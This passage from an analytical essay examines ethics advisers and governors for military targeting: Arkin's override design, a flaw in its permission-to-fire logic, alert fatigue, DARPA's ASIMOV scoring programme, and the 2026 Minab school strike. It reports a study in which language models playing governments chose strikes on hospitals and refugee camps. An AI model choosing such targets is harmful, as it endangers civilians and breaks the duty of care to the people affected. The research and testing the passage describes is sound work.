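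In the Apache scenario, the difficult moment came only after the first attack, when the pilot was told to kill a wounded man. A lesson about prisoners before take-off would have helped only if the pilot remembered it under pressure, while someone on the radio was ordering the opposite. This is the strongest reason for an adviser that also works during the mission.

Arkin and colleagues wrote in 2009 that further experiments were under way to test whether people who used the adviser obeyed the laws of war and rules of engagement more closely than people who did not. The results do not seem to have been published. Arkin's publication list, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, runs to April 2026. Its journal and conference papers include the original workshop paper on the adviser but no later study of its users. Arkin told Weng that the project ended around 2010 and that the team never intended the system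 for use in the field. The recent military work by Arkin and colleagues concerns how to score autonomous weapons in simulation. An unpublished result may exist, but anyone who builds an adviser today has no published evidence that this one changed any decision.

### The second pull of the trigger

The designers provided for two situations during a mission. In the first, the governor has blocked an autonomous robot's attack and the operator wants to lift the block. In the second, a human is controlling the weapon directly and is about to break a rule.

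The two-trigger procedure applies when a human is in direct control. The first pull brings up a warning, and only the second fires. The software keeps checking the rules but can no longer block the shot.

The second pull delays a soldier under fire by perhaps a second, which is an advantage. But the design sets no minimum interval between the two pulls, so an operator who has seen many warnings could learn to pull twice in a single movement, much as people click through notices when installing software. A designer could require a different action for the second step, such as selecting the rule in question from a short list. That would show that the operator had at least read the warning, but it would take a few more seconds. The extra delay seems reasonable for a drone operator thousands of miles away, but not for a crew that is being shot at.

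Most commanders approve a plan or give an order over the radio rather than pull a trigger, so the equivalent of the first trigger pull is when the order enters the computer system. If the order goes out by voice, the software may not register it until the attack has begun. Advisory software for a headquarters would therefore have to be part of the system through which orders normally pass.

### Two keys and a report to the lawyers

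Arkin and colleagues base their approach to overrides on Walzer, who describes four attitudes to the laws of war. People may ignore the laws because breaking them seems to do more good, let them erode slowly because the cause seems urgent, obey them whatever the consequences, or override them only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". The team wanted the robot to always obey the laws, but left open the possibility of humans overriding it in a catastrophe.

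If an operator asks to lift a block, the software would show each violated prohibition with an explanation and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator could ask for more detail, down to the relevant law, and would have to tick off each violation separately. The override would then require two coded messages, sent in the right order by two authorised people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. Neither message could come from the platform that launched the robot. Once both people have agreed, the software would record the override and immediately send a report to legal counsel.

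The second key prevents an override by one angry or panicking person, but is less useful against a bad decision that both people favour. The clash of interests that *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* describes would affect both of them, since an immediate superior usually shares the operator's mission, losses and wish to succeed. An officer from outside the unit would be more independent but slower to reach, and might understand the situation less well.

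The procedure also does not establish that there is a catastrophe. The operator confirms that they understand the violation but does not have to give a reason for it. An adviser could prompt the operator for a one-sentence reason, which reviewers could later compare with what happened. The log would also help detect Walzer's slow erosion, which is hard to see in any one decision but would appear as a rise in overrides from month to month.

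The report to the lawyers works by deterrence. It goes out after the override takes effect, so it cannot stop the attack, but an operator who knows that a lawyer will read about the override within minutes has a reason to reconsider. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that it "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". In that interview, the report goes to military lawyers for review after the action, while in the original paper it would also go to international authorities. Few governments would probably accept a machine that automatically reports their possible war crimes to international authorities, so the narrower version is more realistic. But it depends on the army wanting to know about illegal attacks, and the U.S. Army tried to cover up the killings at My Lai.

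This procedure applies to an autonomous robot. An operator who flies a drone by remote control needs only a second pull of the trigger to override, with no second person. An army that used both procedures would have to treat a switch from autonomous to manual control as an override, since otherwise one person could avoid the second key by taking the controls.

### Why stopping is easier than firing

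An operator can stop the robot without involving a second person or giving an explanation. Arkin described this to Communications of the ACM as "a big red button". The software shows which obligations the operator is neglecting, but it is not allowed to delay the stop.

Overriding a prohibition takes two people and stopping an attack takes only one because a wrongful override may kill someone who should have lived, while a wrongful stop usually leaves the target in place and another chance may come. A mistaken stop could also kill, for example when a robot is covering soldiers as they retreat. But an emergency stop that required a reason would fail in the situations it is meant for, such as when a child runs into view.

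Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits firing. Operators then could not use it to break the laws of war, and the system could err only by holding fire. Public opinion might support this. In Arkin's survey, 59% of respondents thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical.

One reason to keep the override is that some coded rules, such as the one on cultural property, are stricter than the law. A robot without an override could not fire at a sniper in a minaret even if a lawyer confirmed by radio that the shot was legal. The soldiers pinned down below would have to use another weapon, which might be less accurate. It is probably better to leave the override out for rules with no lawful exceptions, such as the ban on killing prisoners, and to keep it where the code is known to be stricter than the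 law.

When a system only advises, the commander can always go ahead, so the designer decides instead how much effort it takes to dismiss a warning and who learns that it was dismissed. Stopping should still be easier than proceeding. A commander who calls off an attack should have to do nothing more, while one who proceeds against a serious warning could have to give a reason that a lawyer will read.

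### A formula that can cancel a stop

The design combines the governor's decision and the operator's override in a single value called permission to fire. It uses the exclusive OR, a logical operation whose result is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

| Governor permits firing | Operator overrides | Final permission | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | The robot holds fire |
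| False | True | True | The operator makes the robot able to fire against the governor's decision |
| True | False | True | The robot may fire, as its orders require |
| True | True | False | The operator stops the robot |

"Override" has no fixed meaning across the rows, although each row is sensible by itself. It reverses whatever the governor has decided, so it means "fire" in the second row and "stop" in the fourth. Arkin and colleagues designed the governor to recheck its rules every time the controller proposes an action, so its decision can change while the override stays the same.

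Suppose a drone has permission to attack a convoy on an open road. The operator notices what looks like a school bus among the lorries and presses stop. Both inputs are now true, so the drone holds fire. A minute later the convoy passes a mosque, and the governor withdraws its permission. The governor's input becomes false while the operator's is still true, so the formula gives the drone permission to fire, even though the operator has pressed stop and the governor has withdrawn permission.

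This is an inference from the published table. Nobody has reported such a fault, and the separate procedures may prevent it. An override that permits firing needs two people and a tick for every violated rule. If the software required both whenever the inputs reached the second row, a leftover stop could never turn into permission. The paper also describes the stop as setting the final permission to false directly, which would be safe while that setting lasted. But it does not state how long an override lasts or what happens to it when the governor changes its decision, and a programmer who worked from the table alone could introduce the error.

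The reverse error is also possible. If two people have lawfully authorised an attack against the governor's decision and the governor then permits it, both inputs are true and the robot does not fire.

Separate signals avoid both problems. Let G be the governor's permission, A an authorisation by two people, and S a stop:

Final permission = (G or A) and not S

This gives the same four results as the original table when the operator uses A to permit and S to stop. But the operator's stop now always holds, even if the governor's result later changes. The authorisation should also apply to only one target and then expire. The governor records an override by marking the rule as inactive, so unless someone reactivated it, permission to attack beside one mosque would also cover attacks beside every other mosque on the route.

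An adviser with no control over weapons needs the same distinction in its records. A court or a commanding officer would want to know whether someone attacked despite a warning or cancelled an attack that the software had found lawful, and a log entry that reads only "commander overrode the system" would not show which.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

A fairly accurate adviser can still be wrong in most of its warnings if unlawful decisions are rare. Suppose commanders submit 1,000 decisions, of which 20 (2%) are unlawful. The adviser detects 90% of the unlawful decisions, giving 18 correct warnings. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 980 lawful decisions, giving 98 false alarms. Only 18 of its 116 warnings, or about 16%, are correct.

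In general, if p is the share of decisions that are unlawful, d the share of those that the adviser detects, and f the share of lawful decisions that set off a false alarm, then

share of warnings that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The warnings are still informative. A decision with a warning is nearly eight times as likely to be unlawful as the average decision, and only 2 of the 884 decisions without a warning are unlawful. But a commander who dismissed every warning unread would be right in 98 cases out of 116, and would have little reason to notice the 18 unlawful decisions.

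Changing one figure at a time shows what would help:

| Case | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| The adviser detects every unlawful decision | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
| Unlawful decisions rise from 2% to 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Reducing false alarms changes the result far more than perfect detection, which barely affects it. As the last row shows, the same software looks much more reliable in a unit that often breaks the law than in one that rarely does, so the most careful commanders will have the most reason to distrust it.

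Designers cannot cut false alarms without making the system less cautious. A system that warns when there is a 30% chance that a building is a hospital will usually be wrong, but it should warn anyway. False alarms also follow patterns. A rule that is stricter than the law will trigger the same mistaken warning every time a unit operates near a mosque, and in a city with many mosques the unit may stop reading warnings within a week.

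The report to legal counsel has the same weakness. Suppose the commanders go ahead after all 98 false alarms and after half of the 18 correct warnings. The lawyers then receive 107 reports, 9 of which concern unlawful attacks. If nobody has time to read them properly, the deterrent effect disappears too.

Doctors who see many irrelevant warnings about drug interactions and allergies from prescribing software tend to dismiss relevant ones as well, an effect known in medicine as alert fatigue. It may develop more slowly in a commander, who probably sees fewer warnings in a day than a hospital doctor does. But a doctor can often check a warning against the patient's records, while a commander may have no quick way to find out whether the people in a house are civilians.

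One remedy is to warn once and then accept the answer. Dennis and Fisher imagine a robot in a smoker's home. It might check that the smoker knows the risks and, if so, never raise the subject again, because people are entitled to smoke in their own homes. Likewise, a commander who has already considered the cemetery next to the target does not need repeated warnings about it. But a commander's decision endangers other people, while smokers mostly endanger themselves, and the facts can change after a warning. The machine should therefore warn again about a risk the commander has already responded to only if the situation changes, for example if a crowd gathers at the site.

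Another remedy is to interrupt the commander only for the warnings that are most certain. A clear violation of a narrow rule could stop the process until the commander responds, while a vague concern could appear as a note beside the plan. In the example above, if most of the adviser's 18 correct warnings were among the 30 it rated most certain, commanders would face 30 interruptions instead of 116, and about half of them would be correct. The builder would have to test whether warnings rated more certain are correct more often.

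### A governor that interrupts people

Arkin's group later built a system that does interrupt people, though in healthcare. It is the robot that sits with a patient who has Parkinson's disease and a carer, and it is the closest thing the group has produced to a working adviser. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, describe its six rules, which they drew from clinical manuals:

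| Rule | What sets it off | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for some time | Suggests calming down |
| No foul language | The patient uses more than a set number of offensive words | Suggests calming down |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the carer, apart from sounds of agreement such as "uh-huh" | Suggests calming down |
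| No withdrawal | The patient stays silent for too long | Asks whether the patient feels bad, or tells a joke |
| Stay for the session | The patient's seat stays empty for too long | Asks the patient to come back |
| Safety | The situation matches a known risk to the patient or carer | Asks them to stop |

The military governor only decides whether to permit an attack. Shim and Arkin's governor has to choose among several things to say or do, so they added a field to each rule that names a response. A machine that advises commanders could use the same field for duties that the original format cannot express. For example, a rule about civilians near the target could carry the response "warn the residents first".

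Several rules can apply at once, so an expert ranks them, with safety at the top. The robot speaks one sentence at a time, only for the highest-ranking rule, though it may add gestures for the others. A commander whose plan breaks four rules might likewise understand one clear sentence about the worst violation better than four warnings at once.

The robot also keeps a short history of its interventions, and if a problem continues after it has responded in a certain way, it stops using that response. This avoids nagging and is sensible when different wording might work better. In a military adviser, it could be dangerous, because a commander who ignored every kind of warning would eventually stop receiving any, despite needing them most. The history should affect how the adviser words a warning, and perhaps whom else it informs, but not whether it warns.

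Five of the six rules in this first version apply only to the patient. The robot responds when a patient shouts but not when a carer quietly humiliates the patient, even though its stated purpose was to protect the dignity of both. This is probably because the clinical manuals were written for professionals who handle difficult patients. By 2017, Arkin was describing to Weng a system that responds when either person yells. An army could easily repeat the first version's mistake by writing rules for the conduct of soldiers but not for the officers who give them orders.

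A specialist in occupational therapy reviewed the rules and said, among other criticisms, that the robot's responses must not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised the rules, programmed a humanoid robot with the system and recorded it in staged scenes. According to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, they then showed the recordings to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about the robot's behaviour. Torres (2017), in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*, reports that the nine participants had mixed reactions. They liked the emphasis on safety but disliked the robot's tone, which they found commanding and critical even after the revision. One promised to "smack" a robot that said "please calm down". Participants also wondered whether both parties would consent to having the robot in the room.

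The study can't show whether the interruptions work, because its nine participants only watched recordings and were never interrupted themselves. Their complaint about the tone still matters, since a person who is already angry would probably take it worse than a bystander. The group also developed gentler methods. Arkin described to Weng a second component that uses small non-verbal cues to steer the two people before an argument gets out of hand, and leaves the spoken interruption for serious cases. Pettinati and Arkin, in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, continued in this direction with a model that identifies trouble in the relationship and then selects an intervention.

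Gentler wording mostly means stating facts about the target and not judging the commander. "Cemetery 80 metres from the target; about 40 people present; no order requires this attack" takes a few seconds to read and gives the commander something to check, without accusing anyone. "You are about to violate the laws of war" invites an argument, and would usually be false in the example with 116 warnings.

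## Testing the adviser's own judgement

An adviser's warning can be wrong because the software has mistaken the facts, for example by taking a school for a barracks. The software may also judge correct facts badly, for example by accepting 30 civilian deaths to destroy one lorry. A visit to the site can expose a factual error. The nearest equivalent for an error of judgement is to have a panel of military lawyers assess the same case without seeing the machine's answer, though the lawyers will sometimes disagree with each other.

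Testing can also miss rare errors. An adviser with an error rate of 3% would still give the right verdict in all of 100 realistic test cases about one time in twenty, so a perfect score cannot safely rule out that rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US forces hit 5,500 targets in Iran in the first twelve days of the war that began on 28 February 2026. At an error rate of 3%, an adviser that checked them all would have misjudged about 165 of them. A convincing test therefore needs thousands of cases, which only simulation can supply.

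### DARPA's plan for measuring ethical judgement

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding an attempt to build such tests through a programme called ASIMOV. The teams develop ways to score autonomous weapons. DARPA does not fund them to develop advisers, the weapons or the software that controls the weapons. It chose lethal weapons as the most demanding case.

In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks for two kinds of score. One, "ethical difficulty", measures how hard it is to act ethically in a given scenario. DARPA leaves the teams to find a formula, but lists complications that should raise the score, such as larger forces, weaker communications, changing rules of engagement and enemy deception. A simulator could run the case of the ammunition lorry thousands of times, moving the houses closer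 in some runs and cutting the video link in others.

DARPA uses "readiness" to describe the machine. It borrows the idea from the technology readiness levels of the 1970s, which rate how close an invention is to practical use. A weapon would get a separate level for each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Separate levels are sensible because, in an average, a high score for record-keeping could hide a low score for control. Each team has to decide how many levels to use and what a machine must do to reach each one.

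DARPA also set targets for the scoring schemes themselves:

| Measure | Meaning | DARPA's example | First-year target | Second-year target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the scheme can score | 800 of 1,000 scenarios: 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of slightly varied scenarios that get the correct score | 30 of 50 scenarios: 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far the scheme can reduce its inputs and still work | 100 inputs cut to 40: 2.5 | None | Not yet decided |

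DARPA's definition of repeatability is inconsistent. Its formula counts correct scores, but its example counts scores that match each other, so a scheme that always returned the same wrong level would score 100% by the example. Small changes should also sometimes change the verdict. Adding an armed lookout to the roof of a mosque changes only a few pixels in an image, but it may change the legal answer.

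DARPA's "test ports" are the most useful idea for someone testing an adviser, because they give the tester access to the software's intermediate steps as well as its decision. Testers need this access because two errors can cancel out. If a machine mistakes a hospital for a barracks and holds fire only because it overestimates the blast, its decision is right by luck, and a tester who looked only at decisions would count it as a success. DARPA also hopes that testers will one day count ethical true and false positives and negatives, which would show how many of an adviser's warnings are false alarms. An adviser would also need tests that a weapon does not, such as tests of whether its warnings give the right reason and arrive in time.

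DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven teams that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. It said they were exploring several theoretical frameworks as well as quantification, safety and assurance, but did not say which team was doing what. The clearest public difference between the teams is that one is a university and the rest are companies, some of them large arms manufacturers.

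A philosopher from a rejected team criticised that mix, complaining to The New Republic that Raytheon, now RTX, would be working out the ethics of weapons it was going to make. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for robot arms control, replied that contractors decide the ethical terms for their weapons anyway. A company that helps write a test has a reason to write one its products can pass. DARPA's plan partly guards against this by having a government team evaluate the schemes and an outside group advise on ethics and law.

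Asaro's deeper objection is that ethics isn't quantitative, and that people develop moral character over a lifetime by making poor decisions and learning from them. This is a stronger objection to claiming that a high score shows good character than to scoring an adviser meant to detect when a plan breaks a rule or rests on doubtful evidence.

"We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," said T. J. Klausutis, the programme's manager at DARPA. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at the agency, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. A well-documented failure would help with that, but only if DARPA publishes it. The agency said that the work would be public and the tools open to everyone. *ASIMOV*, the programme's web page, describes the aims but lists no results, though individual teams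 may have published work elsewhere. DARPA planned for the programme to last 24 months, so it would finish around the end of 2026 if it started soon after the contracts.

Jeremy Davis, another philosopher who applied for the funding, was baffled that nobody was paying attention to the data these systems take as evidence. ASIMOV mostly leaves this problem out. Its stated objective is to measure how a weapon reasons about a situation, not how well it detects and recognises objects. This makes the test cleaner, but a machine could score highly on reasoning and still approve an attack on a school that its data lists as a naval base.

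### Language models that choose targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, reports numerical results from a test of three language models' judgement. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, whose makers all had links to US defence work. In each simulation, six copies of one model played the governments of six unnamed nations in an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, every government chose three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to airstrikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

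Two measures concern the law. The first counts strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, which break the rule of distinction. The second counts strikes on dual-use sites, which have both civilian and military uses, such as a railway station. These strikes may be lawful but need careful weighing. The other two measures are each model's average expected deaths and the expected deaths from its worst strike. To calculate them, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure averaged from three real attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

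| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The gap between Llama and Gemini in strikes on civilian targets is statistically significant, but GPT-4o does not clearly differ from either. The models hardly differed in dual-use strikes, and the region made little difference overall. All three became more harmful as the simulations went on. The average expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing each model with one question at a time would not have shown this increase, which matters because a headquarters would consult an adviser throughout a campaign.

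To put the percentages in the first row in context, each simulation involved 252 choices (six governments making three choices in each of 14 turns), and even Llama attacked a civilian target in only about 1.4% of its choices. That is still far too often for strikes on places such as refugee camps. But half of the available actions were strikes of some kind, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. The casualty figures also ignore the time of day and any warning to residents, so they are useful for ranking the models but not for predicting deaths.

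The game also had each model play a government that orders attacks, whereas an adviser would check someone else's plan. A model might choose badly as a player and still recognise an unlawful plan when asked to review one. The builder of an adviser would have to test that directly, by giving the model both lawful and unlawful plans and comparing its warnings with the lawyers' answers.

Newer models have replaced all three of these, and the study tested none of them, so its figures are weak evidence about the models an army would choose today. The method remains useful because anyone can run the same simulations on a new model. An army would have to repeat them after every update, since an update could change the adviser's judgement even if nobody changed its rules.

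A simpler test gives a model an unlawful order and records whether it refuses. Drinkall describes one such study but argues that refusals are not enough, because many military decisions are neither clearly lawful nor clearly forbidden. A November 2026 study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, is further evidence that refusals are not a stable standard. A refusal is also poor advice, because the commander learns nothing about the target from it. A warning such as "this building may be a school" gives the staff something to check.

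The list of actions given to all of Drinkall's models correctly named each target, so their strikes on hospitals and refugee camps were errors of judgement. Like the tests of Arkin's governor, the simulations classified the targets in advance, so they could not show what happens when the classification is wrong.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes the attack in detail, using satellite images, video, human rights reports and interviews. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 staff. Iranian state media put the total at 182.

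The school stood inside the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once belonged to the base but was fenced off and turned into a school more than a decade before the strike. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated information.

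In a June 2026 report for Bloomberg, which appeared in Russian as ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), Katrina Manson wrote that an American intelligence analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The analyst recorded that a school now occupied the site, which American files listed as a naval base, but did so in a digital tool not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the site several times in the following years without correcting the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies on people typing in changes, and its replacement is years late. Manson also cites a New York Times report that the targeting staff used images that nobody had updated for seven years.

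Commanders also had a more general warning. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that important databases warned that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab, relaying CNN's reporting in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, says the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets.

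These accounts rely heavily on anonymous officials. AP, CNN and Bloomberg all had sources who blamed old or poorly shared intelligence, but only CNN's sources claimed that commanders knowingly bypassed the alerts. Donald Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," and later said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. But Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault.

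Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### What part AI played

Both the American and Israeli militaries used Maven in the war, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Palantir's Maven software combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and handle targets. The US military has also been buying AI for planning. Drinkall lists Thunderforge, a prototype that drafts plans and simulates possible courses of action; a version of Llama adapted for military use; and July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI.

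Maven's part in the strike on the school remains unclear. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), a summary of a later Bloomberg investigation, reports that Pentagon investigators counted old intelligence, old images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command but was not in command at the time of the strike, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

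"Recommended" could describe several failures. If Maven took the site from the official database and put it on a list, the software passed on an old human error. If it identified the site as a military building from images, it made a new error. In either case, the recommendation may have made the staff less inclined to check. Speed could matter even if every recommendation matched the files, because 5,500 targets in twelve days is more than 450 a day, and few headquarters could examine that many closely.

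These possibilities need different remedies. A better image classifier would not have helped if the mistake came from the database. An adviser connected to the same database would probably have approved the target too, and its approval would have looked like independent confirmation. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The expanded use of AI should help if the software compares each entry with new images, maps and analysts' notes, but not if it only compares the entry with copies of itself.

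The strike has also shaped the debate in Congress. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers wanted to see the results of the military's investigation. The same day, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) described steps in the Senate to regulate and restrict the Pentagon's use of AI, but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. Witnesses at a hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

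The Minab case supports those witnesses. If Petraeus is right, a person approved the strike based on the wrong facts, so a law that only required human approval would have changed nothing. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards for civilians. For an adviser, an especially useful answer would be the share of approved targets that someone had checked against recent evidence, and how recent that evidence was.

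### When a warning could have helped

An adviser could have raised a useful warning at several points, but it would have needed different information each time:

| Moment | Information the adviser needed | Useful warning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The analyst's note | "An analyst reports a school at this site; the target entry says naval base" | Correct the entry and protect the building |
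| Later reviews | The note and the unchanged entry | "Nobody has resolved this contradiction since 2019" | Order a new image |
| Approval of targets for the war | The note, or the age of the images | "Images about seven years old; possible school; not rechecked" | Check the site, or leave it off the first day's list |
| Morning of the strike | Live video or reports from the town | "Children are at the site" | Call off the attack if there is still time |

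The earliest warning would have been the easiest to produce and needed no ethical reasoning. A program that compared analysts' notes with target entries could have found the contradiction, if anyone had connected the two systems. According to Manson, at least two databases that analysts use for notes on images have never been linked to the official one. An army that wants an adviser should probably build that link first.

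General alerts about old intelligence were apparently in place by the time commanders were approving targets, but warnings that appear too often are hard to act on. Suppose, as an invented example, that 600 of 1,000 planned targets carry such an alert and the staff can recheck 20 a day. Rechecking them all would take a month. If an adviser could identify the 30 where a note, map or newer image contradicts the entry, the staff could recheck those in a day and a half. The other 570 would still be risky, but the school in Minab would have been among the 30, provided that the adviser could read the note.

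The invented rate may be too optimistic. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence set out to update several thousand old target entries, which according to Manson took more than a year. A warning in the last days before a war would come too late for the staff to update a whole country's files. It could only help them choose which targets to check and which to leave out.

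There was little time left on the morning itself. News of the bombing of Tehran reached the school after about 9:40, and staff began phoning parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools would close. An adviser could have used such an announcement only if its data already showed that the compound contained a school and that Saturday is a school day in Iran. If it had been programmed with a Western weekend, it would have predicted that the building was empty.

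Even if the entry had been correct, the base next door may still have been a lawful target. But an adviser with the school in its data could have suggested using a smaller weapon on the buildings nearest the school, or attacking at night, when the classrooms were empty. Planners can consider such precautions only if they know the school exists.

### Marking facts and judgement separately

The belief that the building belonged to a naval base was an error of fact. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a commander knowingly chose to attack a school, in the way that Drinkall's models chose civilian targets from a list.

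If CNN's sources are right, however, the decision to go ahead despite the alerts was an error of judgement. Even without knowing about the school, the commanders could have known that their information was old. They had to decide how much risk of killing the wrong people to accept in exchange for more targets on the first day. An adviser could have set out that choice for them in those terms, but software cannot determine the acceptable level of risk, just as it cannot determine the value of a life.

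Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, told AP that earlier cuts had stopped the office's work on updating the lists of hospitals, schools and other places that forces must not attack. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of such changes. The cuts may well have removed a chance to catch the mistake, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the analyst's note had gone unused for years before they were made.

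Bryant also said it was well known in the Pentagon that the no-strike list was out of date. This affects how to test an adviser, because DARPA's call includes the list among the things a benchmark might examine. If the school was missing from the list, a machine that approved the attack would get full marks on a test that treated the list as correct. Testers need independent evidence about the sites, such as recent images or local records.

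The Minab case could itself become a test, with several versions of the same target file:

| Version of the file | Right response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old entry, old images, no note | Warn that nobody has verified the target recently | Whether the adviser notices missing facts |
| Old entry and the analyst's note | Warn that the note contradicts the entry | Whether it finds conflicting facts |
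| Recent evidence that the building is an ordinary school | Warn that the law forbids attacking it | Judgement, with the facts supplied |
| Recent evidence that the building is a barracks and no civilians are near | Give no warning | Whether it avoids false alarms |

A machine that warned about every target would pass the first three and fail the last. One that had learned only that schools are protected would pass the third but might fail the first two, which are closest to what happened at Minab. The designers would also have to keep the Minab case out of the software's development. The case is now so well known that a language model may produce the right answer from its training data when given the name, so the test should use invented places with the same pattern of evidence.

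Any such collection of cases depends on armies finding out what their strikes hit. Cohen reports that the first two stages of the American damage assessment were complete within a week and pointed to American responsibility. The third stage, the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, had not begun by early July. One official said the formal investigation was meant to replace it. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but only a handful of officers could see what the people involved had told the investigators. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Without the findings, developers outside the military have to reconstruct the target file from press reports.

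## Measuring whether people heed the advice

A correct warning prevents an unlawful attack only if the commander acts on it. Arkin's team never published a comparison of people working with and without the responsibility advisor, so the evidence has to come from experiments on other systems. Two of these experiments tested future officers, and their results seem to conflict. In the American one, about half the participants changed a decision about millions of lives after an adviser recommended a different principle. In the Australian one, labels on a gunner's screen had no detectable effect on whether participants shot someone.

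### A robot adviser and a human one

For *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell and colleagues recruited 62 US military cadets, aged 19 on average, from a course in military strategy. The cadets spent three months working in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets a robot assistant with a humanlike face and the other 21 a human assistant.

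After a final simulation, each cadet faced an imaginary war and had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives on a five-point scale:

| Option (score) | Soldiers | Civilians | Deaths in total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most die | Most live | 6 million |
| 3 | Losses shared | Losses shared | 5 million |
| 4 | Most live | Most die | 5 million |
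| 5 | All live | All die | 4 million |

A higher score means more civilian deaths. The fewest people die under option 5, but all of them are civilians.

The cadets answered three times, first without advice. Each then read the adviser's written recommendation to minimise total deaths, which meant choosing option 5, and answered again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant choosing option 1, and the cadets answered a third time. Neither recommendation added any facts about the war.

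After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer: 20 of the 41 with a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human (48%). Nearly all of these changes were in the recommended direction. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and so did six cadets who had not changed the first time. Every change in this round was towards fewer civilian deaths.

| Median score | Before advice | After advice to minimise total deaths | After advice to minimise civilian deaths |
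|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Robot adviser | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| All cadets | 2 | 3 | 2 |

About two-thirds of the cadets gave the same answer at the end as at the start. Of the others, 19 protected civilians more than at the start and one protected them less. The human-advised group's lower final median may be due to chance.

The effects of the robot and the human did not differ detectably, but that does not prove they were equally persuasive. With groups this small, the true shares of cadets who changed their answer could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

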